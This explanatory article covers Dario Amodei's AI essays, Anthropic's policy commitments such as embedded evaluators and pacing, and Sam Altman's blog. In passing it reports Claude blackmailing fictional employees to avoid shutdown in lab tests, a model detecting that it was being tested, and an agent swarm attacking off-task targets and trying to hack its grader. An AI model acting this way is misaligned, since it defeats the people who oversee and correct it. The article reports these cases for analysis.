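# Dario Amodei's essay site and the public writing of other AI company leaders

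## What Amodei publishes on his site, and how the essays are written

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has published long pieces about AI under his own name at darioamodei.com since October 2024, separately from the company's website. Anthropic is an American company that makes the Claude family of AI models. It is a frontier AI company, one of the few, like OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable models. It is also a public benefit corporation, which means it is legally committed to a stated public purpose alongside profit. Readers of the pieces have to judge how much is Amodei's own opinion and how much indicates what Anthropic will do.

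Amodei briefly describes his background on the site. He earned a doctorate in biophysics at Princeton and worked at Stanford's medical school and at Google Brain before becoming vice president of research at OpenAI, where he led the development of the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. He also co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. His training in biology is relevant because his best-known prediction is about biology. The site has five headings: essays, short posts, research, op-eds and interviews. Only the essays and short posts are writing he did for the site.

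### Seven pieces in twenty-five months

Amodei began in October 2024 with *Machines of Loving Grace*, about how good a future with AI could be. Two short posts followed, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025 and *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April. He published his next piece, *The Adolescence of Technology*, on the dangers of AI, nine months later in January 2026. Amodei's own list of his writing up to that month has only these four pieces, which confirms the nine-month gap, though the gap applies only to writing for the site and not to his op-eds or interviews. The intervals have since shortened, with *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June, *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* in November. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) dates the September piece to the weekend of the 12th and 13th.

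Four of the seven pieces date from 2026. The later pieces are also more tied to events. The two long essays could have come out in almost any month, but in September Amodei was reacting to a particular security incident and to what he saw as a sudden acceleration since the summer.

Published word counts for *Machines of Loving Grace* range from 10,000 to 14,700. The higher figure, from Axios' *Shield your eyes*, fits the text, which has about 91,000 characters including its 29 footnotes. A count of 13,000 is roughly right for the main text alone, and 10,000 is too low. *The Adolescence of Technology* is longer, at about 131,000 characters with its 46 footnotes, or about 21,000 words. A reading of it without the notes on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026) lasts nearly two hours.

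Amodei files only these two under "essays". The web addresses of the three later pieces put them among the posts, but they are not all short. The June one is about 6,000 words, and he refers to all three as essays.

### *Machines of Loving Grace*

Amodei dislikes the usual term for human-level AI, artificial general intelligence, because he thinks it has gathered too much hype. He prefers *powerful AI*, by which he means a model, probably similar in form to today's language models, that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can do anything a person can do remotely through a computer, and do it better than the best people. It can work alone on tasks that take hours or weeks, asking for clarification when it needs to. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment. The computers that trained it could run millions of copies, each working at ten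 to a hundred times human speed, separately or together. He summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Much of the essay depends on the number of copies, because a million of them could do the work of a whole scientific establishment.

How much faster would such a country get things done? Amodei rejects two answers. One is that AI would improve itself and solve everything within days, which ignores the time it takes to build hardware and run experiments. The other is that extra intelligence would add very little, because data and institutions hold everything back. He borrows an idea from economics and asks about the "marginal returns to intelligence", or how much being smarter helps with a given task when the task also needs other things. (An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots.)

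Amodei lists five things that might limit what intelligence can achieve. Cells and animals grow at their own speed. Data can be missing, as in particle physics, where there are plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are chaotic, so even an enormous increase in computing power extends forecasts only slightly. Human laws and habits impose limits, as do the laws of physics. Many of these limits weaken over time. For example, an AI can't make a mouse grow faster, but it might invent an experiment that doesn't need the mouse.

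Amodei's famous estimate comes from applying this to biology. He means a "virtual biologist" that directs the whole research process, not a tool for analysing data that other people collected. He claims that a tiny number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of all progress in the field. Most are methods, such as CRISPR gene editing or genome sequencing. He thinks powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, and that the rest of biology and medicine mostly follows from them. At ten times the usual rate, five to ten years of work would produce fifty to a hundred years of progress.

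The argument therefore depends on the tenfold multiplier. Amodei notes that the same few researchers make these discoveries repeatedly, which looks like skill rather than luck. He also argues that many could have come earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. He adds that the discoveries often start as scrappy side projects and that most don't depend on one another, so many teams could pursue them at once. This is decent evidence that talent is scarce in biology, but much weaker evidence for any particular multiplier. The same people may keep succeeding partly because early success brings money and good students, and a discovery that looks overdue in hindsight once had to be picked out from many ideas that went nowhere.

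Amodei calls the figure a guess. He is open to a thousand years of progress happening in five to ten years, but "very skeptical" of a hundred years happening in one. These views are consistent, even though the first implies an average rate at least as high as the second, because he treats experiments as a fixed delay. Everyone has to wait for results, but any number of projects can run in parallel. That is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why he chose ten rather than three or fifty.

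Amodei responds to the objection that clinical trials are slow by arguing that drugs would get through them faster if AI produced ones with large effects. He says trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, and measuring a small benefit takes a huge study. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID, which had large effects, in nine months.

From this he predicts the end of most cancer, the prevention of Alzheimer's disease and lifespans of around 150 years, and he applies the same reasoning to mental illness. He says he is less confident about the topics that follow. He calls growth of 20% a year in poor countries a "dream scenario" and sees no strong reason to think AI favours democracy. He offers little more than some possibilities for how people will earn a living.

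The essay describes what might happen in the five to ten years *after* powerful AI arrives, if everything goes right. People who quote it as a forecast tend to omit both conditions. Amodei himself loosened the one about timing in September 2026, when he wrote that AI "could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years", counting from the present.

### *The Adolescence of Technology*

The companion essay came fifteen months later. Amodei opens with a scene from the film *Contact*, in which a panel asks an astronomer what single question she would put to an alien civilisation. She would ask how it survived its "technological adolescence". The image does some quiet work. Adolescence is something one goes through, and Amodei calls the arrival of AI a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable", so by the end of the first paragraph the option of not building it has gone. He argues for this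 only near the end: if one company stopped, others would carry on, and if the democracies stopped, the autocracies would carry on. (By September he was asking for a slower pace himself.)

Before describing the dangers, Amodei sets three rules for discussing them. The first is to avoid "doomerism", by which he means both the belief that doom is certain and a "quasi-religious" way of thinking about risk. The second is to admit uncertainty, since AI may not advance as fast as he expects and the dangers may never appear. The third is to intervene "as surgically as possible". Companies can set whatever rules they like for themselves, but a law also binds people who don't believe in the risk and might turn out to be right, so he wants light regulation first and heavier regulation if the evidence supports it.

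Amodei then asks what a national security adviser should worry about if a country of 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel laureate, appeared in about 2027. He gives five answers and tries to pair each with defences.

The country might have aims of its own, a danger he calls *autonomy risk*. Much of his evidence comes from Anthropic's laboratory tests, in which Claude sometimes blackmailed fictional employees who were about to shut it down. Testing before release is only a partial safeguard, because one Claude model could tell that it was being tested. As defences, he proposes training the model's character on a written "constitution" of values, studying its internal workings (interpretability), monitoring models in use and publishing what goes wrong, and passing laws that make every frontier company disclose its safety practices.

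Amodei also worries that AI might help anyone who uses it, including someone who wants to release a plague. He argues that the people able to do this now mostly have careers and a lot to lose, while a disturbed loner who might want to do it lacks the skill. A patient AI tutor would teach him. Anthropic runs filters that block answers related to biological weapons, which account for close to 5% of the cost of running some of its models. Amodei also wants targeted laws, better vaccines and better air purification. To what he considers the best objection, that very few people would actually carry out such an attack, he replies that one would be enough.

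The third worry is that someone uses the country to seize power, through drone armies, mass surveillance, propaganda or superior strategy. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the first concern, then democratic governments, then undemocratic countries with large datacenters, and then AI companies, which he admits is "somewhat awkward" for him to say. He would deny China advanced chips and arm democracies with AI, but forbid them to use it for mass surveillance or propaganda at home. He would also put AI companies under close watch.

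The fourth class of risk is economic. Amodei expects AI to disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and he can imagine personal fortunes in the trillions. He proposes collecting better data on job losses, encouraging businesses to do more with the staff they have, philanthropy by the rich and, eventually, progressive taxation. The fifth class covers other side effects of very rapid change, such as people letting an AI tell them what to do all day. For this class, unlike the others, he lists no defences and only hopes that trustworthy AI will help people find some.

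Amodei concedes that the remedies conflict. Building AI carefully takes time that an autocracy could use to catch up, and the tools that defend a democracy can also be used against its citizens.

### The argument over "doomerism"

People who worry about AI more than Amodei does object most to how he describes their position. He says they believe that training an AI on many goals teaches it that power helps with nearly all of them, so it will come to seek power and push humanity aside. Amodei thinks they have mistaken "a vague conceptual argument" for proof. He writes that the argument assumes an AI will single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal, whereas Anthropic's researchers keep finding a jumble of humanlike personas inside their models.

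The pessimists' argument doesn't depend on an AI having a single goal. Money, computing power and freedom from being switched off are useful to an AI with a hundred goals for the same reason they are useful to an AI with one, so finding many motives inside Claude does little to weaken the argument. Amodei's term "quasi-religious" is a criticism of tone. He also attributes the pessimists' position to nobody in particular, which makes it hard for a reader to check whether he has it right. For the opposite view, that nothing can go wrong, a footnote names the AI researcher Yann LeCun.

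Amodei's position has some merit. He objects mainly to the word *inevitable*, and he accepts a more modest version of the worry, that AI systems are capable, increasingly independent and hard to control, and that some of their odd behaviour will sooner or later be both persistent and destructive. That is enough to justify most of what he proposes. He is also surely right that it is hard to predict from first principles how a trained system will behave.

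But Amodei also writes that models become more coherent over long tasks as they get more capable. If so, the jumble of personas is evidence about current models and is least informative about the future models he fears. The essay is a good source for Amodei's own views but a poor one for those of the pessimists.

### Habits of style

Amodei often uses fiction and poetry to frame his arguments. *Machines of Loving Grace* takes its title from a poem by Richard Brautigan and closes with a novel by Iain M. Banks in which a player from a humane society beats an emperor at the empire's own game. In June 2026 Amodei compared governments to Treebeard, Tolkien's slow-moving tree, and wrote in the last section that "Treebeard and his forest are waking up." The January essay has a section headed with a line from *2001: A Space Odyssey*. These references seem at odds with his complaint that other people's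 warnings sound like science fiction, as he acknowledges in a footnote to the Banks passage ("I am breaking my own rule").

Amodei has given his own life a more prominent place in the essays over time. In 2024 he mainly made a few remarks about having worked in biology and neuroscience. In January 2026 he mentioned that his sister had found Claude more helpful than her doctors during a difficult pregnancy. By September he was writing in the first paragraph that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he himself survived an early-stage cancer. Part 2 begins with his start as a biologist. These openings establish that he badly wants the benefits before he talks about slowing down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds them the most frustrating thing about the essays, because Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if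 everyone does their job but doesn't really argue for it.

Amodei also has a habit of describing two extreme positions and then arguing for one between them. He does this with the speed of progress in 2024, with the likelihood of AI rebellion in January 2026, and again in September, when the extremes are not building AI at all and building it recklessly. The middle position is sometimes the best one, but it is worth checking each time whether anyone holds the extremes as he describes them.

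Amodei hedges often, using "to be clear" at least fifteen times in the January essay. Some of his frankest admissions are in the notes. In one, he concedes that rules Anthropic had set for itself were "silly in retrospect".

He also repeats himself deliberately. The January essay reprints the 2024 definition of powerful AI almost word for word, and Quartz counted the phrase "country of geniuses" twelve times in it. The repeated definition makes his forecasts easier to compare. In October 2024 he wrote that powerful AI could come "as early as 2026". In January 2026 he wrote that it could be one to two years away, and in June he thought it likely if current trends held for "a year or two longer". Over those twenty months, his estimate of the time remaining stayed about the same while his confidence grew.

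Amodei's two long essays and the June piece are personal essays, but a good part of Anthropic read them in draft. At the end of each, he thanks outside readers and "many" of the company's staff.

### How the January essay came out

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, posted his 21,000-word essay on Monday 26 January 2026 and also publicised it through the news media. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* had the 38-page text before publication and ran a digest of its most alarming passages, presented as a warning to the world. The next day Amodei discussed the essay with Tom Llamas on NBC's *Top Story*, according to *Dario Amodei on AI's Adolescence* (2026) on Stellar Moments, a site that summarises interviews.

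Little of the alarming material was new. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, Kahn (2026) noted that Amodei had been giving these warnings for years. He had made the prediction about white-collar jobs on stage at Davos only the week before, but coverage of President Trump's speech overshadowed it. Kahn found the remedies more newsworthy, especially the call for redistribution through taxes. He did not doubt that Amodei meant what he wrote, but he also called the essay a "novella-length marketing message", because businesses like models that are reliable and easy to control, safety work helps to produce them, and Amodei keeps returning to the constitution that sets Claude apart from its rivals.

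Kahn checked an older prediction too. Early in 2025 Amodei had said AI would be writing up to 90% of software code within six to nine months. By January 2026 that was largely true inside Anthropic, but at most other businesses the share was between 20% and 40%.

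## How the essays relate to Anthropic's official policy

Amodei uses his site to give his own opinions, argue for policies Anthropic already supports, and make new commitments on the company's behalf. He often does all three in one essay without marking where he moves from one to another. A reader can usually tell them apart by checking what Anthropic published under its own name around the same time.

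### Two posts from 2025

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek alarmed American investors with a model that was cheap to train and nearly as good as the best American ones. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei argued that US limits on selling advanced chips to China mattered more than before, although many people had concluded from the model that the limits had failed. His reasons were that DeepSeek's costs were roughly in line with the usual fall in training costs, and that the strongest models would soon need millions of chips.

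About two weeks later, Anthropic published a statement on its website about the AI summit in Paris, using "we" throughout. It called for more attention to the supply of chips and of the machines that make them, a position Amodei shared and had argued for in his post. The statement also predicted that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a phrase Amodei had introduced four months earlier, would exist possibly by 2026 or 2027.

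*The Urgency of Interpretability*, from April 2025, is harder to classify. Most of it argues for studying the internal workings of models, and its main request to governments, light rules that make companies disclose their safety practices, was already in the Paris statement. But Amodei also presented it as Anthropic's goal, not just his own hope, that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He attached no penalty to missing this goal, and "reliably" and "most" are loose enough that people could disagree about whether Anthropic had met it.

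### June 2026: from disclosure to binding rules

At the end of 2025, Anthropic was still asking Congress for a transparency law. It would require developers to publish how they assess serious risks, and their test results when they release a model, but would not "lock in specific technical approaches". Amodei explained why in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so a detailed law would probably have targeted the wrong ones. Anthropic had already made this mistake with its own voluntary rules, where requirements that turned out to matter little could take up 95% of the compliance work. A company can rewrite its own rules more easily than a legislature can rewrite a law.

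He now thought the time for disclosure alone had passed. What changed his mind was mainly Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose ability to find security flaws had unsettled the whole field of cybersecurity. He wanted rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator, with tests that a model must pass before release. Anthropic released a legislative proposal along with the essay, and Amodei listed its elements:

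- A qualified third party must test every model above a set amount of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other three.
- The government can block or deter the release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk in those areas, with protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.
- Either a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects can do the testing.
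- Companies must protect their model weights (the trained parameters), regularly attack their own systems to find weaknesses, and work with the government against major threats.
- Companies must promptly report safety incidents in the four areas.

The proposal has details that the essay lacks. Quartz (2026) reported that it would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but only if the developer earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research and development. According to Creative Collaboration's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* (2026), the proposal ties fines to a company's global revenue. Rozen (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*, that Anthropic also asked Congress not to override state AI laws without a "rigorous" federal one. Anthropic (2026) admitted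 in the proposal that it was more confident about some parts than others.

The same day, Anthropic published a second framework, on job losses, and Amodei promised "substantial financial backing" for both. The frameworks correspond to only two of the essay's five chapters. The other three also make many proposals, including faster approval of new drugs, a ban on using fully autonomous weapons at home, a right to good AI advice for anyone facing government action, and a coalition of democracies that shares chips among its members and denies them to adversaries. Amodei's wording also differs between chapters. On testing he writes "our proposal includes", but on civil liberties he offers "some policy ideas we should consider", so it seems sensible to read the testing proposal as Anthropic's position and the civil liberties ideas as his own. Press coverage tended to miss this distinction. The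 Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* opened by reporting that Anthropic had published the essay.

### July 2026: a company position in the first person

Amodei (2026) published *Our position on open-weights models* on anthropic.com, under the heading "Announcements", rather than on his own site, though it looks like another of his essays. It appeared on 27 July, the same month that a Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3, reached the level of the best American systems. US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using such models, and Amodei was answering some people who had accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business.

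Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful models than the United States has, a risk that hardly depends on whether anyone can download them. He asked instead for mandatory safety testing, tighter chip controls and action against distillation (training a model on the answers of a stronger one). Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight…*, described the post as Anthropic's formal position. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* listed it with the manifestos other executives published that month.

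Both descriptions are fair. The title uses "our", but the byline is Amodei's and he often writes "I". He also offers his own earlier writing as evidence of what the company thinks. He says anyone who has read it should know that he doesn't consider bans useful, and in the same sentence he turns to what Anthropic has never advocated. For the two dangers that worry him most, he refers readers back to *The Adolescence of Technology*.

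Amodei's personal site does little to distinguish his views from Anthropic's. *Policy on the AI Exponential* has no disclaimer saying that the views are Amodei's alone, and neither of the pacing essays opens with one. The site's description for links identifies him as chief executive of Anthropic and explains what Anthropic does. RealClearPolitics' *Proposed Principles for AI Legislation* (2026) linked to the November essay on darioamodei.com with a button labeled "Read it on Anthropic".

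### September 2026: a pledge and what followed

*We Must Pace the Frontier* is the clearest case of Amodei making company policy in an essay. He was alarmed that AI had been speeding up its own development (recursive self-improvement) since about the summer. He was also alarmed by an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

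Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier AI company would take in embedded evaluators, outside assessors with ongoing, employee-like access, who would report incidents and check that the company keeps its safety commitments. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law gets in the way. Third, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic could do only the first by itself, and Amodei wrote in bold type that it was "unilaterally committing to this step now".

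The company treated this as binding within a week. On 18 September, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced a partnership with the consulting firm and called it a step toward the commitment "made in our CEO's essay". Each firm expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

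Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, begins "Last month, we committed", with a link to Amodei's personal site. Anthropic had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. The team had six people, with company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic gave up any veto over what METR publishes but kept the right to remove information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it finds a removal justified, according to Syzov's Ukrainian report *Anthropic lets independent researchers look under the hood* (2026).

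METR published two reviews on 5 November. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at how much AI was speeding up research inside the company. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. For this assessment Anthropic could remove *any* non-public information, not just the much narrower categories announced in October. METR and Anthropic may have agreed these terms separately.

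Anthropic acted on the pledge quickly and gave outsiders access. They published a disagreement with the company, but the public can't check a good part of their reasoning.

### November 2026: five principles, six weeks and fourteen days

In Part 2 Amodei returned to legislation with five principles. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. Every frontier company would have to let in embedded evaluators. A speed limit would stop AI from building its own successors without human involvement, probably by making a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve later ones. The fifth principle, pacing, would mean holding back models that reach certain capability levels until safety and security have caught up.

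This goes well beyond the June proposal, which was mostly about whether a company could release a model to customers. Amodei now wanted the government to be able to block training and internal use as well. His language is tentative ("I suggest an early outline"), and he switches to "we" when describing what Anthropic had already done.

Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the paragraph that gives the reasons, which were to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning that the model reliably does what its developers intend. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months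 apart. As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, noted that the announcement came less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the figures through its model of AI progress to estimate how long the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reported a median of only two to three days, though he thought the model slightly underestimated the effect. The estimate is small because the rest of Anthropic's research continues while the training run is delayed.

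The 14-day wait has a larger effect, provided Anthropic keeps it up for as long as AI is accelerating its own development. Lifland estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same forecasting model and found that the 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are limited because researchers carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. The two results are not independent, and any forecast of this kind depends on many guesses about how AI research works.

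Amodei and Lifland are also measuring different things. Six weeks may be a real sacrifice for a company with rivals close behind and still add almost nothing to the time the world has to prepare. That time matters more by Amodei's own standard, since he had written in September that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. Even the 60-day wait he wants in law comes to about four months in Gould and Bostock's calculation. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, said the 14 days left him nearly speechless. However, Amodei did call the wait a "first small step", and a reader commenting on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which the model leaves out.

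### What changed and what didn't

Amodei did change his mind about slowing down, and he explains why. In September, he wrote that the idea of a pause or slowdown had "made little sense" in 2023 because there was nothing useful to do with the extra time. Models then couldn't deceive anyone much or act coherently in the world, so studying them for alignment risks would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. He thinks there is almost no end to what can be learned from current models.

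This is a decent argument about one use of time, but it leaves out the others. Lawmakers could also have used two more years, and in June Amodei himself had complained that Congress moves far too slowly for AI.

He still rejects a pause. In November he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, but gave no criteria for deciding that. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, use the pause to show China that the United States is serious, and resume slowly only if negotiations fail.

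Anthropic had been a little more open to a pause than its chief executive, and earlier. On 4 June it wrote in a company blog post that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Six days later, Amodei published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, in which he proposed no slowdown. He called for one three months after the company's post. These positions were compatible, since Anthropic could want the option of a pause without wanting to use it. But someone who read only Amodei's personal site would have thought that Anthropic first considered slowing down in September.

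### Karpf's objection

Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, thinks the September plan has a central gap. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replied that those supervisors are there only because the government requires it, under threat of heavy fines. He also asked who would pay the evaluators. If Anthropic's investors do, he argued, they aren't independent. If they earn far less than Anthropic's own staff, they will end up applying for jobs there, where he had seen entry-level positions advertised at around $400,000. Karpf drew a comparison with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in a fraud. He also quoted another critic, SE Gyges, who argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

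Karpf wrote this on 17 September. The next day Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, which began as Arthur Andersen's consulting arm and separated from it before Enron fell. Accenture makes its money helping businesses use AI, so his worry about commercial ties applies more to it than to METR, which has at least contradicted Anthropic in public. He is plainly right that the present arrangement lacks legal force. METR could report that Anthropic had removed most of its best evidence, but had no power to make Anthropic restore any of it.

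Karpf goes too far when he says Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself. In the same essay, Amodei called on governments to require evaluators at the other companies, and Anthropic's June proposal already included fines and a power to block releases. The November principles would turn the voluntary arrangement into a legal duty. Amodei also wrote that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas, and that obeying it should not protect companies from lawsuits over harm they cause through carelessness. He thinks liability alone is not enough, so he wants it alongside regulation. Mowshowitz, often a critic of Anthropic, strongly agreed about the states and liability.

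Only some of the proposals benefit Anthropic, though Karpf claims they all do. Chip controls and action against distillation hurt its Chinese competitors, and mandatory tests cost least for a company that already runs them. But the thresholds in the June proposal spare small rivals, which a company trying to shut them out would be unlikely to suggest, and keeping liability intact leaves Anthropic open to expensive lawsuits. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, relayed a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on news of the November announcements. One morning's trading in a newly listed stock is weak evidence, but the rise makes it harder to treat the delay as proof that Anthropic puts safety ahead of money.

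Karpf accepts that Amodei means what he writes, but objects to a company with so much at stake shaping the rules it will have to follow, even if its intentions are good. He would rather see existing agencies use the powers they have. He points to Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the commission could already be much more aggressive in holding AI companies liable for the harm their products do.

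## Sam Altman's blog compared with Amodei's site

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has blogged for much longer than Amodei. In a 2015 post, quoted in Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". His blog is much more varied than Amodei's site and includes a list of seventeen pieces of career advice, job adverts for a fusion company he invested in, and notes on OpenAI's product launches.

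Altman (2025) wrote seven posts between January and early October of that year. In the first, "Reflections", he describes how OpenAI's board fired him on a video call in 2023. "Three Observations" is about the economics of AI, and "The Gentle Singularity" is about the decade ahead. In September he wrote a short tribute to two OpenAI researchers, Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor, and then "Abundant Intelligence", in which he announces the goal of building a factory that can produce a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week. The last two posts are about Sora, OpenAI's video app.

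In his Sora posts, Altman made promises on his company's behalf, as Amodei did in his September essay, but Altman's were about a product. He wrote that most users should feel, looking back over six months, that Sora had made their lives better. If they didn't, OpenAI would make significant changes, and if those failed, it would withdraw the app. He didn't promise to publish what users said, so outsiders couldn't hold him to this commitment. Three days later, he announced that copyright holders would get more control over how people used their characters.

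"Three Observations" has the most formal argument of the seven. Altman claims that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources spent on it, so each equal gain in intelligence requires multiplying the resources again. He also claims that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year, and that the value of steady gains in intelligence grows faster than exponentially. If each gain costs ten times as much as the last but is worth more than ten times as much, further spending is worthwhile, and he therefore sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon. His conclusion depends on the claim about value, the only one he gives no data for. If value rose only in proportion to intelligence, each gain would cost more than the last but be worth the same, which would be a good reason to stop spending.

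M.G. Siegler, in *Observations About Sam Altman's Observations*, thought this personal post read rather like an official OpenAI one, and wished Altman would pick one place to publish. The post opens with "Our mission", and Altman says in a footnote that his definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) doesn't alter OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft. He calls the footnote silly and blames journalists for it.

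In April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house. In a post that day, Altman called public fear of AI "justified", said that democracy must remain more powerful than companies, and asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric". Platformer's columnist, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, replied that Altman himself had spent a decade raising the alarm. OpenAI had lobbied against a California safety bill and for a weaker AI Act in Europe. That lobbying is a better guide than the post to what OpenAI wanted from legislators, though a company can oppose particular bills and still believe in democratic control.

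### "The Intelligence Age" and "The Gentle Singularity"

Altman published his best-known essay, "The Intelligence Age", on its own subdomain rather than his blog in September 2024. In about 1,100 words, he argues that people today can do more than their ancestors because society has accumulated knowledge and tools, not because their genes have changed, and that AI will add to that stock. He writes that deep learning (training large neural networks on data) worked, improved predictably with scale, and kept getting more resources from companies. He concludes that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, and that the main task is to make computing power cheap enough for everyone to benefit.

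In *An AI Call to Arms*, Siegler found the timing of Altman's post its most interesting feature, since OpenAI was then raising more than $6 billion. He also offered several other possible motives, and the timing alone can't show which was right. In February 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing the Intelligence Age* said the company's first television advertisement, shown during the Super Bowl, marked the start of what "Sam has called the Intelligence Age".

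"The Gentle Singularity", from June 2025, is about 1,600 words long and bolder. Altman writes, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He describes several feedback loops. AI helps researchers build better AI, which he calls a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". The money AI earns pays for more datacenters, and eventually robots will build more robots. As datacenter construction becomes automated, he expects the cost of intelligence to fall to near the cost of the electricity it uses. He calls the singularity "gentle" because he expects people to get used to each wonder quickly, so the change will feel manageable.

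### How the two men differ

Amodei defines "powerful AI" with a list of abilities. Altman mostly doesn't define what he is predicting, and he uses "superintelligence" without saying what would count. His timeline of "a few thousand days" from September 2024 is also loose, since two thousand days would end in March 2030 and three thousand in December 2032.

Altman was relaxed about jobs in 2024, writing that he had "no fear that we'll run out of things to do" and that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter. Amodei's January 2026 warning about entry-level office jobs was far starker, but Altman had moved some way towards him by then. In "Three Observations" he worried that the balance of power between capital and labour could "easily get messed up", and suggested giving everyone on Earth a "compute budget". In "The Gentle Singularity" he expected whole classes of jobs to disappear, but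 thought a richer world could afford new policies and that people would find new things to do, partly because they care about other people and not much about machines.

Altman and Amodei differ more on risk. *The Adolescence of Technology* is entirely about the dangers of AI and what to do about them. In "The Gentle Singularity", Altman proposes solving alignment first, then making superintelligence cheap and widely available. The order matters, but he doesn't say what should happen if superintelligence is built before alignment is solved. He knew of the danger, since he had written about it in 2015. In 2023 he and Amodei signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

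Altman also asks less of his readers than Amodei does. In 2024 he wanted more computing power, and in June 2025 he wanted society to start discussing broad limits on how people may use AI. Amodei asks governments for particular laws, chip controls and taxes. Because his requests are specific, readers can disagree with them more easily, which is useful in a policy essay.

### The forecasts so far

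Altman wrote in June 2025 that 2026 would "likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights". He was right, since by April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model was finding unknown security flaws in decades-old open-source software, as Platformer noted. But the prediction was fairly safe because he never said how novel an insight had to be. It is too early to judge his forecast that 2027 may bring robots that can do tasks in the real world.

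At the start of 2025, Altman also wrote that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. The figures for AI-written code that Kahn gave in January 2026 suggest that this prediction was most accurate for software.

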